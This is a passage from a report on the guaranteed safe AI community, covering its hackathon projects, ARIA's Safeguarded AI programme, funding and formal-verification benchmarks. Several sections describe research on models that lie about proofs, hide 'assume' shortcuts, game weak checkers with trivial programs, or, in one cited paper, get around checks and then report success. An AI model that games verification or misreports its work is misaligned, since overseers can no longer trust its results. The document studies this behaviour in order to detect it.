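
### Mentors on other subjects

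MATS is one of the largest of these programmes. According to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, it has had 446 fellows in four years and offers each new fellow a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing and a research manager for 12 weeks. A commenter, apparently a past speaker at the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, wrote on Orpheus Lummis's funding proposal for the seminars that guaranteed safe AI was under-represented in "onboarding programmes such as MATS", in other talk series and in the AI safety community generally. The commenter gave no figures and was arguing for funding the seminars because so little else existed.

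The project list of SPAR, a part-time remote programme, gives some support to this claim. SPAR offered 137 projects in spring 2026. Of the first 50 listed, only one proposed to use formal verification, and it was mainly about interpretability. At least two others had "verification" in their titles, but they were about checking that countries keep to an agreement on AI.

Several mentors had links to guaranteed safe AI but offered projects on other topics. Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, who had given a seminar on building AI systems that people can read, wanted help comparing AI companies' safety thresholds. Dawn Song, who had presented at the San Francisco summit, co-led one project on detecting harmful intent inside a model and another on automated red-teaming. Two researchers from LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's organisation, offered a project on how one misbehaving model might corrupt another.

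For the same reason, MATS's own programme is hard to judge. Its *Summer 2026* page lists LawZero among the research groups for a round of 120 fellows, but this doesn't show what those fellows worked on. MATS alumni also co-founded Theorem, a company that uses AI to automate formal proof. The commenter was probably right about the full design with a world model, a specification and a verifier, but less clearly right about formal methods in general.

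Another way in needed no application. *Progress Report #1* (GasStationManager, 2024) described a website, Code with Proofs: the Arena, where people post programming challenges with a specification in Lean. Anyone can submit a program with a proof, which Lean then checks. By November 2024 some users had contributed solutions and new challenges. The site's main purpose was to collect data for training AI systems to write code, so contributors got practice and automated checking, but no supervisor.

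### A weekend on specifications

Apart Research, which runs short research sprints on AI safety, and the nonprofit Atlas Computing held the Secure Program Synthesis Hackathon from 22 to 24 May 2026. *The Secure Program Synthesis Hackathon* (2026), the registration page for the Montréal site, lists four tracks.

The first track was specification elicitation, getting a formal specification out of documents, old code or people's stated requirements. If the gas tank's manual only says "do not overfill", somebody has to find out that this means 10 bar. The second was specification validation, checking that a specification captures what people intended. If an engineer types 100 bar by mistake, a proof may still succeed, but the tank will burst. In the third, participants would use one specification to generate several programs and rank them. In the fourth, they would attack proof tools, for example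 by feeding odd inputs to the core of a proof assistant until it accepted a false proof.

A dispute earlier that year shows why two of the four tracks were about specifications. Symbolic Software (2026) examined libcrux, a cryptography library that the company Cryspen had formally verified. It reported that the specification for one encryption method had computed a different function from the official standard since its first version in August 2024. Nobody noticed the mismatch because the developers had also marked the proof that the program matched this specification as "admitted", which tells the tool to accept it without checking. Completing that proof would not have made the library follow the standard. This is one party's account, but supporters of secure program synthesis were soon using libcrux as a warning.

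The proof tools also have weaknesses. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* supports using AI for formal verification but disputes the common assumption that formal work can't be sloppy. Proof assistants were designed mainly for users who want a correct proof, whereas an AI system rewarded whenever the checker accepts its work may find a way to pass without one.

The organisers streamed briefings to the local sites, held talks on three days and recorded some of the talks. The Montréal AI safety group that Lummis runs, which has about 1,600 nominal members, organised the site there. Four people had registered for it by mid-May, just over a week before the start. More may have signed up later, and there were participants elsewhere, but Apart does not seem to have published a total.

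The number of entries is also uncertain. Apart Research lists nine sprint projects dated 25 May 2026, the day after the hackathon ended. The list doesn't name the event, but the date and subjects make it almost certain that these projects were entries, though there could have been others.

| Project | What the team tried to do | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Chorus | Work out a function's unwritten requirements from the programs that use it | Recovered a requirement missing from a Python function's documentation |
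| CwicSpec | Guess specifications for C functions from their inputs and outputs | A prototype, held back by too large a search |
| IDCS | Clarify a vague request before writing the code | Success on hidden tests rose from 73.3% to 96.2% |
| Safety specification repair | Find and fix faults in AI-written rules for biosecurity | Caught 98.9% of faults, against 63.3% for small manual test suites |
| Mutation verification | Use altered Dafny programs to improve specifications | No figures in the summary |
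| RAFT | Add types and contracts to researchers' Python code | A small model's detection of bugs and backdoors rose from 46% to 95% |
| TrajectoryCheck | Check that generated code behaves consistently as it runs | No figures in the summary |
| Oracle study | Use a second model to help repair failed Dafny programs | Slightly faster, with one extra task solved |
| Hollow Proofs | Test whether models lie about their proofs | No lies in a pilot on two models |

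Chorus shows how hard elicitation can be. Python's `groupby` function groups matching neighbours in a list. Given red, red, blue, red, it returns two red groups, so a programmer who wants one group per colour has to sort the list first. The team inferred this requirement from how programs used the function in 30 places. But a programmer looking for unbroken runs of a colour is right not to sort. Common practice can suggest a specification, but somebody still has to decide whether it applies to a given program.

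The biosecurity project most closely resembled the gatekeeper in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. A policy might require clearance, training and an unexpired approval before someone gets access to sensitive material. A language model turns the policy into a formal rule, but it may leave out the expiry date without flagging it. The team checked that each rule covered every obligation, compared its decisions with the policy on sample requests, and tested whether changing one detail of a request had the right effect. They also used Z3, an automated solver, to search for counterexamples. When they gave these to the model, it repaired 29 of 30 rules.

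Those 30 rules were simulated, and the team planted its own faults in another 60, so the near-perfect detection rate applies to the kinds of mistake the team had thought of. The method also seems to need a precise version of the intended policy to compare against, which many organisations would have to write first.

### Catching a lie about a proof

When a language model says something false, it may be lying or mistaken. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) points out that developers often treat tests of accuracy as tests of honesty. MASK's own test relies on what a model appears to believe. The Hollow Proofs team objected that such a test can't independently check the belief, and they looked for a setting where a machine could determine the facts.

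The team chose Verus, a tool for proving things about Rust programs. It checks whether a proof holds, but it also accepts without proof any statement the programmer marks with `assume`. This is useful in a draft, though it can make a proof meaningless. For the gas tank, one could assume that the pressure never exceeds 10 bar and then "prove" it in one line. Verus has a stricter mode that rejects such shortcuts, so the team could tell when a model had used one.

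The test checks for two kinds of dishonesty. A model produces a "hollow proof" if it hides a shortcut in the proof and then denies doing so. It tells a "grounded lie" if it claims under pressure that a proof succeeded, although it judges that the proof failed.

A model that wrongly says its proof is complete may be overconfident rather than lying. The team therefore asks instead whether the last check passed. The model has already seen that result, so the team counts a false answer as a lie. They also compare the model's stated belief with the verifier's result, and give no verdict on honesty if that belief is too unreliable.

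They wrote 121 tasks of graded difficulty and tried the method on two versions of DeepSeek's V4 model. Both reported their results honestly under deadline pressure, although both had shown that they could cheat. This is mildly reassuring about those two models under one kind of pressure. But because neither model lied in the pilot, it is still unclear how well the test would detect lying.

Other researchers have had mixed results. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* covers a related form of cheating, in which a model translates a problem into Lean unfaithfully to make it easy to prove. There was no evidence that GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1 did this systematically on 303 logic problems when they wrote the translation and the proof together. But *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), published two months after the hackathon, describes an AI agent that tried to get around weak checks while writing verified security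 software, then reported success. Even with a strong prover, some faults were found only through ordinary tests or human review of the specifications. A model's honest report in one setting is therefore not a good reason to relax the checks in another.

### Fifty Dafny tasks

Another team studied what happens when a proof fails. In a standard method called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a model writes a program, the verifier rejects it with an error message, and the model tries again. The team added an "oracle", a second model that looks for an input on which the program fails. Suppose the program should find the largest number in a list, but starts by assuming the answer is at least 0. The oracle could point to the list −3, −5, for which the program returns 0 instead of −3.

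The team used 50 Dafny tasks from *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), the collection Ehrenborg had presented at the seminars. Their first oracle was Anthropic's Sonnet, a model no more capable than the one writing the code. The system solved the same number of tasks overall with and without the oracle. With it, the system solved three more tasks by the second attempt, raising the share from 66% to 72%. Among the 42 tasks solved both with and without the oracle, nine were solved faster with it and six more slowly. This difference could easily be chance, since a fair coin tossed 15 times lands heads at least nine times in about 30% of cases.

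They then tried Opus, a stronger model, which helped solve a task that had failed every time before. Sonnet's output showed only that the proof had timed out, while Opus's output identified a particular lemma, a smaller theorem used as a step in the proof, that the program needed to call. The team concluded that the quality of an oracle matters more than having one.

That is plausible, since an error message is more useful if it explains what to fix, but the evidence is a single task. Dafny also left little room for improvement, because the system already solved at least 42 of the 50 tasks without help. Lean would have been a harder test, since models had done far worse with it on the same benchmark.

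### Four months, mostly unpaid

The organisers invited the best hackathon teams to apply for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship, which Apart Research and Atlas Computing had planned for June to September 2026. In Apart's partnered fellowships, the partner provides mentors, while Apart recruits participants, manages projects and supplies computing. The organisers told potential mentors that they could use the four months to judge whom they might want to hire.

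Mentors had a week to apply, from 28 April to 5 May. Dougherty published an emergency edition of his newsletter, *Apply to Mentor Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship by May 5th* (2026), because he thought many of his readers would make good mentors. He was helping to rate the proposals, and hinted "very informally and unofficially" that he would give extra points to direct work on AI security. The fellowship had 14 mentors or project streams. The mentors included Mike Dodds of Galois, who had spoken at the Proof Scaling Meeting, and the programming-language specialists Erik Meijer and Shriram Krishnamurthi.

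The fellowship's research areas were almost the same as the hackathon's tracks. Fellows would work in small teams, and the organisers required no particular background. The application deadline was originally 26 May, two days after the hackathon, but *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis Fellowship* lists it as 31 May, so hackathon teams had a week to turn their weekend's work into an application.

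Fellows were unpaid by default but could ask for a stipend if they needed one to take part. They had to commit at least eight hours a week, and a listing on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* gives a range of 8 to 30 hours, with computing and conference travel provided. Someone with a full-time job could manage eight hours a week, but over four months that is only about three and a half ordinary working weeks, very little time to learn a proof language and produce a publishable result. MATS can attract people who need an income because it offers a stipend and housing, while the fellowship was better suited to people who already had an income, including experienced engineers who wouldn't leave their jobs for a summer.

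Apart doesn't seem to have announced how many people joined the fellowship, and no paper from it appears to be public yet. The timetable had final submissions in August or September and a demonstration day in September or October, so it would be early for papers.

### Where the world model went

Dougherty and his co-authors write the goal of secure program synthesis as P ⊢ (S ⊨ φ), meaning that P is a proof that the software S satisfies the specification φ. The formula covers two of the three parts of guaranteed safe AI, with φ as the specification and P as the verifier's certificate, but has no symbol for the third, the world model. It also has no equivalent of the D that Jeannette Wing added to a similar formula to include assumptions about data.

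The omission affects what a specification can describe. Supporters of secure program synthesis point out that φ has to refer to what the program does, so nobody can write it without knowing the program. The gas tank's specification refers to the pressure in the tank, so it would stay the same if the owner replaced the controller and all its software. But nobody can check that specification without a world model.

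This may be a small loss for ordinary software, such as the position paper's translation from C to Rust. The work also helps the more ambitious plan, because the tank's checker is itself a program. Better tools for eliciting specifications would help whoever has to decide what counts as a safe tank.

But none of the hackathon's tracks asked participants to predict the effects of an action outside a computer, and none of the nine listed projects did so. Even the biosecurity team modelled only who may have access, not what might happen after somebody gets it. A newcomer interested in world models would have had to interpret one of the tracks loosely to work on them.

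Like the organisers, ARIA chose software when it opened a funding call on cybersecurity in 2026. Its 2024 programme thesis had used electricity grids as an example. The *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* (2026) promotes formal methods as a way to prove that a system stays within its specification, which would rule out whole classes of attack. ARIA concedes that this would address only some of the dangers, but argues that closing off cyberattacks would let defenders concentrate their limited resources on the rest.

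## Who organised the activities and who paid for them

Several nonprofits and individuals each ran one or two of the activities around guaranteed safe AI, and most published little about the cost.

| Activity | Organiser | Known support |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley workshop, April 2024 | FAR.AI | FAR.AI hosted it; cost not public |
| Monthly seminars | Horizon Omega, formerly Horizon Events | $6,000 grant for part of 2024; crowdfunding for 2026 |
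| Newsletter and paper club | Quinn Dougherty | Optional payments from newsletter readers; no other funder named |
| San Francisco summit, March 2025 | Evan Miyazono, Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber | Sponsorship from the Beneficial AI Foundation; venue from FutureHouse |
| Hackathon and fellowship, 2026 | Apart Research and Atlas Computing | Mentors, project managers and computing; total cost not public |

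Guaranteed safe AI was a small part of FAR.AI's busy events calendar. FAR.AI's *Deep dives into trustworthy & secure AI* lists the Berkeley workshop alongside a forum on AI security in Paris and a policy conference that FAR.AI ran with RAND and two other think tanks. FAR.AI could therefore easily move on to other subjects, and it largely did.

The summit's three organisers had different employers. According to the Guaranteed Safe AI Summit site, Miyazono runs Atlas Computing, a nonprofit that builds prototype AI tools for writing formal specifications. Ammann worked on ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, and Goldhaber had moved from FAR.AI to the Future of Life Foundation. The summit was a side project for all three, which may be one reason the follow-up they were considering probably never took place.

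The organisers also helped with each other's projects. Orpheus Lummis, who runs the seminars, had worked for Atlas Computing as an events consultant. Dougherty helped rate the mentors' proposals for the fellowship that Atlas Computing ran with Apart Research. The five groups in the table were therefore not fully independent, since some people were involved in more than one.

### The seminars' budget

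Only the seminars have a public budget. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made grants to reduce risks to humanity's future, gave Lummis about $6,000 for six months of the series in 2024. In his funding proposal for 2025, on the crowdfunding site Manifund, he wrote that he and his colleagues had paid for most of the 2024 work themselves.

In that proposal, Lummis offered to work a day and a half a week running 12 seminars, a weekly newsletter on AI safety events, and an online "unconference", where participants set the programme. He would do this for $3,000 and some of his own money. With over $35,000, he could also hold events in Montréal and pay other people to help. The appeal seems to have failed, because his later proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, says that the series had raised nothing in the previous 12 months.

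The later proposal, for 2026, had three funding levels. With no money, the seminars would continue "sporadically and without commitments". For $10,000, Lummis would commit to one a month, at about $830 each, mostly for his own time. For $30,000, he would add the debate, the mixers and the website, and hire a part-time second organiser who could stand in for him.

By the end of 2025, Horizon Omega had secured money for the 2026 seminars and thanked its crowdfunding contributors. It doesn't seem to have published the total. It probably raised about $10,000 or more, since it said that the seminars were funded and that none of its other projects were. There was no sign of the debate or the mixers by the summer of 2026, so it may well have raised less than the full $30,000.

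The Long-Term Future Fund, the seminars' one known institutional funder, has since closed. A new Transformative AI Fund will replace it, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*. Lummis may be able to apply there, but he will have to show that a small seminar series is a good use of the new fund's money.

### What £59 million pays for

ARIA gives the budget of its Safeguarded AI programme as £59 million, well over 2,000 times the larger of the two budgets Lummis requested for 2026. ARIA mostly pays for research and Lummis wanted to pay for meetings, so the two aren't direct competitors. But the difference matters for a community because researchers who can watch a seminar in their free time still need a salary to spend a year on a problem.

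Much of ARIA's money has gone to university researchers. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of the nine teams that ARIA funded to work on applications. One team, led by Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, wanted to give quantitative guarantees for AI systems that run business processes. The other, SAGEflex, focused on Britain's electricity grid.

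A low-carbon grid will connect millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries. Small changes in when these devices use power could free up as much energy as several large power stations, but there are too many devices for one central controller. SAGEflex was exploring a method in which many AI agents each make local decisions and learn to work together. Grid operators haven't adopted the method because nobody can guarantee that it is safe. The team therefore planned to write safety specifications, a series of test problems and software for comparing solutions. This work is close to what the position paper proposed, and is far more than a volunteer could do in their spare time.

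ARIA also gave its researchers a shared goal, which the seminar speakers did not have. The 22 projects it funded on the programme's theory were meant to produce a single document, about as long as a dissertation, defining languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates.

University researchers lead 16 of the 22 theory projects, two independent researchers lead one each, and small companies, institutes and nonprofits lead the other four. The grant holders include Alessandro Abate, a co-author of the position paper, and Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham, who co-wrote the preface to the 2025 proceedings of the Symposium on AI Verification. ARIA's money therefore went to researchers who already had their own community, and it gave them a reason to work on the problems that supporters of guaranteed safe AI cared about.

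The programme does much less for people outside it. In its 2026 funding call, ARIA promises two events where funded teams can compare methods and meet possible users, and invites them to regular events with grant holders from its other programmes. Students can't simply sign up for these events as they could for a seminar. Applicants can look for partners on an online platform, but ARIA wants teams that already have deep expertise and usually requires more than half of the work to take place in the UK. A beginner outside the UK would therefore get more from a free seminar.

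### How ARIA changed course

The programme originally had three technical areas. The first was to build the mathematical languages and software. In the second, machine-learning researchers would build AI systems that could use those tools. In the third, other teams would try out the results in fields such as energy and medicine.

For the machine-learning part, ARIA planned to give £18 million to one non-profit organisation, which would have to meet high standards of governance and security. ARIA first funded a few teams to develop full proposals over three and a half months. It then opened the competition to everyone, with a deadline of 1 October 2025.

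ARIA never awarded the grant. In an interview that November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that many of the abilities he had wanted the non-profit to develop would probably soon arrive anyway. He told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would more likely than not reject every applicant. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, as did ARIA's chief executive.

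Dalrymple's reasoning is persuasive for some of the work. AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make their models better at writing code and proofs, so £18 million from ARIA might have added little. The reasoning is less persuasive for the governance and security standards. Better models won't necessarily lead AI companies to adopt the standards ARIA wanted, and the cancellation meant that ARIA would not fund an organisation to show how those standards could work.

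ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. They had been meant mainly for controlling physical systems such as power grids, but Dalrymple now wanted them to cover software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents too. ARIA would publish them as open source, and he hoped AI companies would use them to train new models. This could also speed up the AI progress that had upset ARIA's plans, though the companies were already training their models on formal mathematics.

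In early 2026, ARIA redirected the applications area as well. It cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical systems but let the existing projects, such as SAGEflex, run to their scheduled end. It was considering extensions for a few of the most successful.

ARIA says it had wanted to show companies a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. This made sense as long as developers might keep the most dangerous systems off the open market, but ARIA concluded that events had disproved this hypothesis. A gatekeeper can prevent harm only if people have to go through it, and ARIA had come to expect that many people could bypass it.

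### A new director and a second thesis

Dalrymple handed the programme over to Ammann in spring 2026, after almost three years as director, and became its technical adviser. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains that directors typically serve for three years, with a possible extension of two, so he stepped down at about the normal time. Ammann had worked on the programme from the start and, by ARIA's account, had effectively been running it alongside him.

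In May she published a new plan, *Programme Thesis v2.0* (Ammann, 2026), which has two technical areas, tools and applications. It gives another reason for the change of direction. The first thesis had aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should only operate through gatekeepers. Ammann now thought countries were less likely to agree on this in time, so the programme would instead try to make society more resilient.

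This is a significant change for guaranteed safe AI. The original programme tried to limit what a powerful AI system could do, whereas the new one mainly uses AI to strengthen things that an AI system, or a person using one, might attack.

However, Ammann kept much of the older plan, including world models. The theory teams still work on modelling physical systems and uncertainty, and the thesis lists power grids, medical devices and vaccine supply chains among possible later applications. It also raises the question of how groups of people with different attitudes to risk can agree on a specification, which the hackathon's tracks barely covered. But ARIA will look for its first big demonstration in software, where world models can be simpler.

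Dalrymple had already suggested an example in November, a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Many of these systems once used dedicated wires but now use the internet, where attackers can reach them. If the gas tank's gauge sent its readings over the internet, such a firewall could help stop an attacker from altering them.

### The call for cyber defence

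The funding call came out on 20 May 2026, two days before the Secure Program Synthesis Hackathon. ARIA set aside £20 million, about a third of the programme's budget. It planned to give three to six "Blue Teams" about £2.5–3.5 million each to build important software and prove it secure, and one "Red Team" £2–3 million to attack what they built.

The teams work in eight-week cycles. A Blue Team spends six weeks building and verifying a piece of software, while the Red Team watches and prepares. The Red Team then has a week to break in. In the last week, the Blue Team studies the results and agrees with ARIA on its next target. The attacks are necessary because a team may have left something out of its specification.

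ARIA expects most Blue Teams to have two to four people. A team can spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average cycle, which would fund the larger version of Lummis's seminar budget for about eight years. Computing could use roughly half of a team's grant over the seven or eight cycles before the programme ends in November 2027.

ARIA is relying heavily on AI for this work. According to the call, verifying the seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. At that rate, four people working for 15 months would verify about 1,700 lines. A kernel is unusually hard to verify, but these teams will still need AI to do most of the proving to finish anything as large as a remote-login server, one of ARIA's examples.

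The security part of the plan has some precedent. A decade ago, the American defence research agency DARPA showed in its HACMS programme that formally verified software could withstand determined attackers, even in a crewed helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. But ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that better code could stop. The rest comes from methods such as tricking employees into giving away their passwords.

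ARIA planned to choose the first teams by the end of July and start work on 1 September. On 4 September it opened a further round for Blue Teams, with a deadline of 31 October, and said it would announce the successful applicants from the first call "in the coming months", so it is too early to judge the results. By 4 September ARIA had also moved the programme from a group of projects called "Mathematics for Safe AI" to one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

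### Depending on a few people

Accidents involving Lummis and Dougherty had already interrupted the seminars and the newsletter. Lummis listed a "single point of failure" among the risks in his proposal for 2025, and he wanted a second organiser for 2026 to reduce that risk.

He also had many other commitments. In June 2025, during the six months without seminars, Horizon Omega helped run a workshop in Louisville on the limits of controlling AI. Its participants issued a statement arguing that reliable control of increasingly autonomous AI will eventually become impossible in principle, which is almost the opposite of what supporters of guaranteed safe AI hope to show. That autumn, Horizon Omega started a series of AI safety events in Montréal and had run 18 talks and workshops by the end of the year. In *Ω Labs is open in Montréal*, Orpheus Lummis (2026) announced a shared workspace for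 people in AI safety, which opened on 1 May. This work did not necessarily delay any seminars, but it took up the time of a small group, most of whom were volunteers in 2025.

Lummis did pass on one project, Horizon Omega's newsletter on AI safety events, which had grown to over 1,000 subscribers. Alignment Ecosystem Development had been a partner on the newsletter for more than a year, so it knew the work when it took over in autumn 2025. The seminars and Dougherty's newsletter had no comparable partner.

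ARIA was much better prepared for a change of leader. It had a successor who knew the programme and the researchers, and the contracts for the tools continued unchanged. But a few people still had a great deal of power over it. They ended an £18 million competition, apparently in two conversations, after several teams had spent months preparing for it. Ammann had coordinated the position paper and helped to organise the summit before she took charge of the programme, so supporters now depend on her in several ways.

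The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. In her thesis, Ammann lists unanswered questions about the programme, including who will then maintain the open-source tools, write documentation and look after new contributors.

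## Who took part and what work came out of it

A research community is more than a group of researchers who know one another and speak at the same meetings. Newcomers keep working on the subject, and people outside the founding group do some of the main work. Members collaborate more than once, and they share problems or benchmarks so that teams can compare results. The activities also continue when an organiser leaves.

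None of these signs is enough alone, because friends can keep a seminar going for years and a benchmark can attract strangers who don't care about its makers' larger aims.

### Comparing the names

The table gives one indication of how far guaranteed safe AI spread beyond its founders. It compares the 17 people who wrote the Dalrymple et al. position paper with the presenters and organisers on the Guaranteed Safe AI Summit site, and with the speakers at the seminars that Lummis listed for 2024 and Horizon Omega listed for 2025. The 2026 row covers the four talks on public record, by Ehrenborg, Teuber, Singh and Moon, and is probably incomplete.

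| Activity | Total | By authors of the position paper |
|---|---|---|
| Summit presenters, March 2025 | 9 | 7 |
| Summit organisers | 3 | 2 (Ammann, Goldhaber) |
| Seminar talks, 2024 | 8 | 2 (Bengio, Omohundro) |
| Seminar talks, 2025 | 6 | 2 (Tan Zhi-Xuan, Barrett) |
| Known seminar talks, 2026 | 4 | 0 |

Nine of the 12 people who presented at or organised the summit co-wrote the paper, but its co-authors gave only four of the 18 seminar talks. This difference was partly deliberate, since the summit's organisers wanted leading researchers, while Lummis invited anyone with related work to apply to the seminars. Only Bengio, Omohundro, Barrett and Evan Miyazono are listed for both the summit and the seminars.

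The lack of authors among the four talks in 2026 doesn't show that they had lost interest. Authors gave two in every seven talks in 2024 and 2025, and at that rate four talks in a row would include no author about a quarter of the time. But seven of the 17 authors appear on neither list, including Joar Skalse, who co-led the drafting. They may have attended the summit as guests, who aren't listed on its site.

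Of the eight speakers since the start of 2025 who hadn't written the paper, at least three worked with or near people who had. Agustín Martinez Suñé, who spoke in January 2025, was working with Tan and about to join a group at Oxford under Alessandro Abate, another author. Benjamin Plaut worked at the Berkeley centre that Stuart Russell founded. According to Lummis, Theodore Ehrenborg was at the Beneficial AI Foundation, which had sponsored the summit, and at PIBBSS, the research initiative that Ammann co-founded.

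Samuel Teuber and Gagandeep Singh are better examples of outside interest, because neither has an obvious link to the founders. But Teuber's paper had appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, and he gave his talk in April 2026. Singh brought three papers and had funding from the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy, according to Lummis (2026) in *GSAI Seminar May 2026*. The seminars gave their work a new audience, but both would almost certainly have done the work without them.

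The 18 talks had 19 speakers, and nobody spoke twice. That is normal for a series that wants variety, so the speaker lists don't show who kept working on guaranteed safe AI. Other records show that at least two people who were not founders, Martinez Suñé and Ronak Mehta, stayed involved for a year or more. Mehta presented at the Proof Scaling Meeting in December 2024, was following up on the paper club's discussion two months later, and supported the seminars' funding appeal in late 2025.

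At least one possible newcomer had trouble joining a seminar. On the LessWrong page for Teuber's talk, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, 2026), a reader commented that they had looked through the website and couldn't find a link to the call. The organisers saw the comment only after the talk, apologised and sent the recording.

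### A program that always answers zero

Two people who had taken part in the paper club created FVAPPS, the benchmark of Lean programming tasks. In *Proving the Coding Interview*, Dougherty and Mehta (2025) explain one of the 4,715 tasks in the published version, in which a candidate in a crooked election wants every vote at the lowest possible cost. Each voter has a price, but will also vote for free once a certain number of other people have joined.

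Suppose there are five voters, who need 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5 others before they join for free. The fifth can never join for free, because there are only four others, so the candidate has to buy that vote. The first voter then joins for free, followed by the second and third, and then the fourth. The answer is therefore the fifth voter's price.

A model has to write a program that finds the lowest cost, then prove four theorems about it. The first three are that the cost is never negative, that it is never more than the sum of everyone's prices, and that it is zero if no voter needs anyone else to join first. The fourth is a single case in which one voter has a price of 5 but needs no others, so the cost is again zero.

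Dougherty and Mehta gave a person ten hours to write the program and prove one of the theorems. Writing the program took all ten hours, partly because the person had to prove in Lean that the program would eventually stop. Anthropic's Sonnet also wrote a program, but couldn't prove the second theorem in 100 attempts.

*CLEVER* (2025), which introduced a rival benchmark, includes a much quicker way to pass, a program that ignores the voters and always returns 0. All four theorems are true of this program, and their proofs are very short. The program is useless because its answer always means that votes are free. To exclude it, the specification would have to require the smallest sum that wins every vote.

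In this task, the proofs were very hard for a sensible program and easy for a useless one, so training a model to prove as many of these theorems as possible might teach it to write useless programs. *CLEVER* concludes that benchmarks should require proof of a program's full behaviour instead of a few selected properties.

Dougherty and Mehta warned that their theorems might not cover everything a user would want. They also graded the tasks. For 2,089 of them, Sonnet found a program that passed some simple tests, and for 1,083 of those, an automatic search also failed to find a counterexample to the theorems. These checks can catch a false theorem but not a true one that is too weak.

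Many of the 30% of theorems that Sonnet proved in the trial were weak and easy to prove, such as showing that a number that can't be negative isn't negative. Dougherty and Mehta manually sorted the proofs of the first two theorems in each task and found nontrivial ones in only nine tasks for Sonnet and five for Google's Gemini.

According to the paper's acknowledgements, Jason Gross, who had joined the discussion about what the paper club should read, gave feedback. FAR.AI, which had hosted the Berkeley workshop, provided administrative support, and Anthropic paid for the use of its models. Dougherty and Mehta don't mention the seminars, the mailing list or any meeting. They ran their experiments in early November 2024, a month before they presented the benchmark at the Proof Scaling Meeting, and Dougherty announced it on guaranteed-safe-ai in February 2025. People in the network clearly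 helped to produce FVAPPS, but the only documented use Dougherty and Mehta made of the organised activities was to publicise it.

The criticism is a good sign because it shows outsiders had read the benchmark closely enough to find its weak point. Miyazono told the mailing list that the *CLEVER* team was mostly from the University of Texas at Austin, where people were already working on AI-written proofs. FVAPPS therefore contributed to work on a shared problem, but that problem belonged to a larger field than guaranteed safe AI. Nobody seems to have produced a comparable benchmark for world models that several groups in guaranteed safe AI used.

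### SafePlanBench and the first $500

The mailing list's clearest practical help went to SafePlanBench, a planned test of whether AI agents can make safe plans. Martinez Suñé began the underlying research in the summer of 2024 on a three-month PIBBSS fellowship that paid him $4,000 a month. He and Tan were developing the planning method he later presented at the seminars. Their early results looked good, but they had tested the method on only a small set of problems.

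The Manifund appeal *Seeking funding to develop and evaluate a new benchmark* proposed to generate problems automatically and compare the applicants' method with language models that plan alone. The applicants estimated that minimal experiments would cost $1,500, tests on ordinary models about $5,000, and tests on models that reason at length before answering about $9,000. They would count the project as a failure if they couldn't carry out a systematic test, but not if the test showed that their method didn't work.

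Miyazono gave his $500 within about a day of Martinez Suñé's message to the mailing list in January 2025. Ben Goldhaber also supported the appeal, and Austin Chen of Manifund added a small donation because he trusted the two men's judgement. The money covered a third of the cost of the minimal experiments. The small network helped, because a donor who didn't know the two men would have had to judge the technical proposal.

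The team built a generator for problems in which a robot moves between rooms and picks up or drops objects. They could vary the number of rooms, objects and safety rules. Some rules are much harder to plan around than others. "Never enter the kitchen" only removes one room from the map, but a rule that certain objects may never be in the same room affects the order of many later moves. Martinez Suñé hoped to use the known difficulty of each kind of rule to predict how often a language model would break it.

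He never finished SafePlanBench in its original form. The appeal fell short of its target, but by November 2025 an outside grant had made up the difference. He later closed the project because it had become part of work funded by an ARIA grant, and reported that the donations had mainly paid for early experiments. His research had meanwhile moved towards formal guarantees for AI systems in general.

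One result was *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, a paper accepted at the Symposium on AI Verification. A supermartingale is a quantity that, on average, never rises from one step to the next. Suppose every state of the gas tank has a score that is never negative and is at least 1 whenever the pressure is above 10 bar. If the score starts at 0.01 and never rises on average from one minute to the next, the chance that the pressure ever passes 10 bar is at most 1%. The score is therefore a certificate that anyone can check against the world model. The paper's method produces such certificates for systems that learn by trial and error, and it can handle more complicated rules about the order of events.

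Martinez Suñé's path is the best evidence that a newcomer could enter the field and stay. He went from a fellowship to a seminar talk, a small grant, a research post, a larger grant and a paper. Tan, Abate and Goldhaber, who co-wrote the position paper, helped him at different points. The mailing list also helped, but he might well have succeeded without it, since the fellowship came first and ARIA's grant did much more than the donations to keep the work going.

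### A library for computer science

*CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger project and could be useful to far more people. It is meant to be a computer science equivalent of Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and proofs that anyone can build on. Lean owes much of its popularity among mathematicians to Mathlib.

One of their examples is merge sort, a standard method that orders a list by splitting it in half, sorting each half and merging the results. One theorem is that the output is in order and contains exactly the same items as the input. Without the second condition, a program that always returned an empty list would pass, like the election program that always returns 0. Another theorem gives an upper limit on the number of comparisons. For 1,000 items the limit is 10,000, whereas comparing every item with every other would take almost 500,000.

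The second theorem depends on the programmer marking each comparison by hand so that Lean can count it. If the programmer forgets one, the proof can still be correct even though the count is wrong. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to add more precise models of a computer's running time.

They also want to verify everyday software. They are developing a simple language called Boole, and they hope tools will eventually translate programs from languages such as Rust and C++ into it. Other tools would turn each program and its specification into theorems for a person or an AI system to prove in Lean. They want CSLib to make it possible, by the end of 2027, to verify at least one large, real system from end to end.

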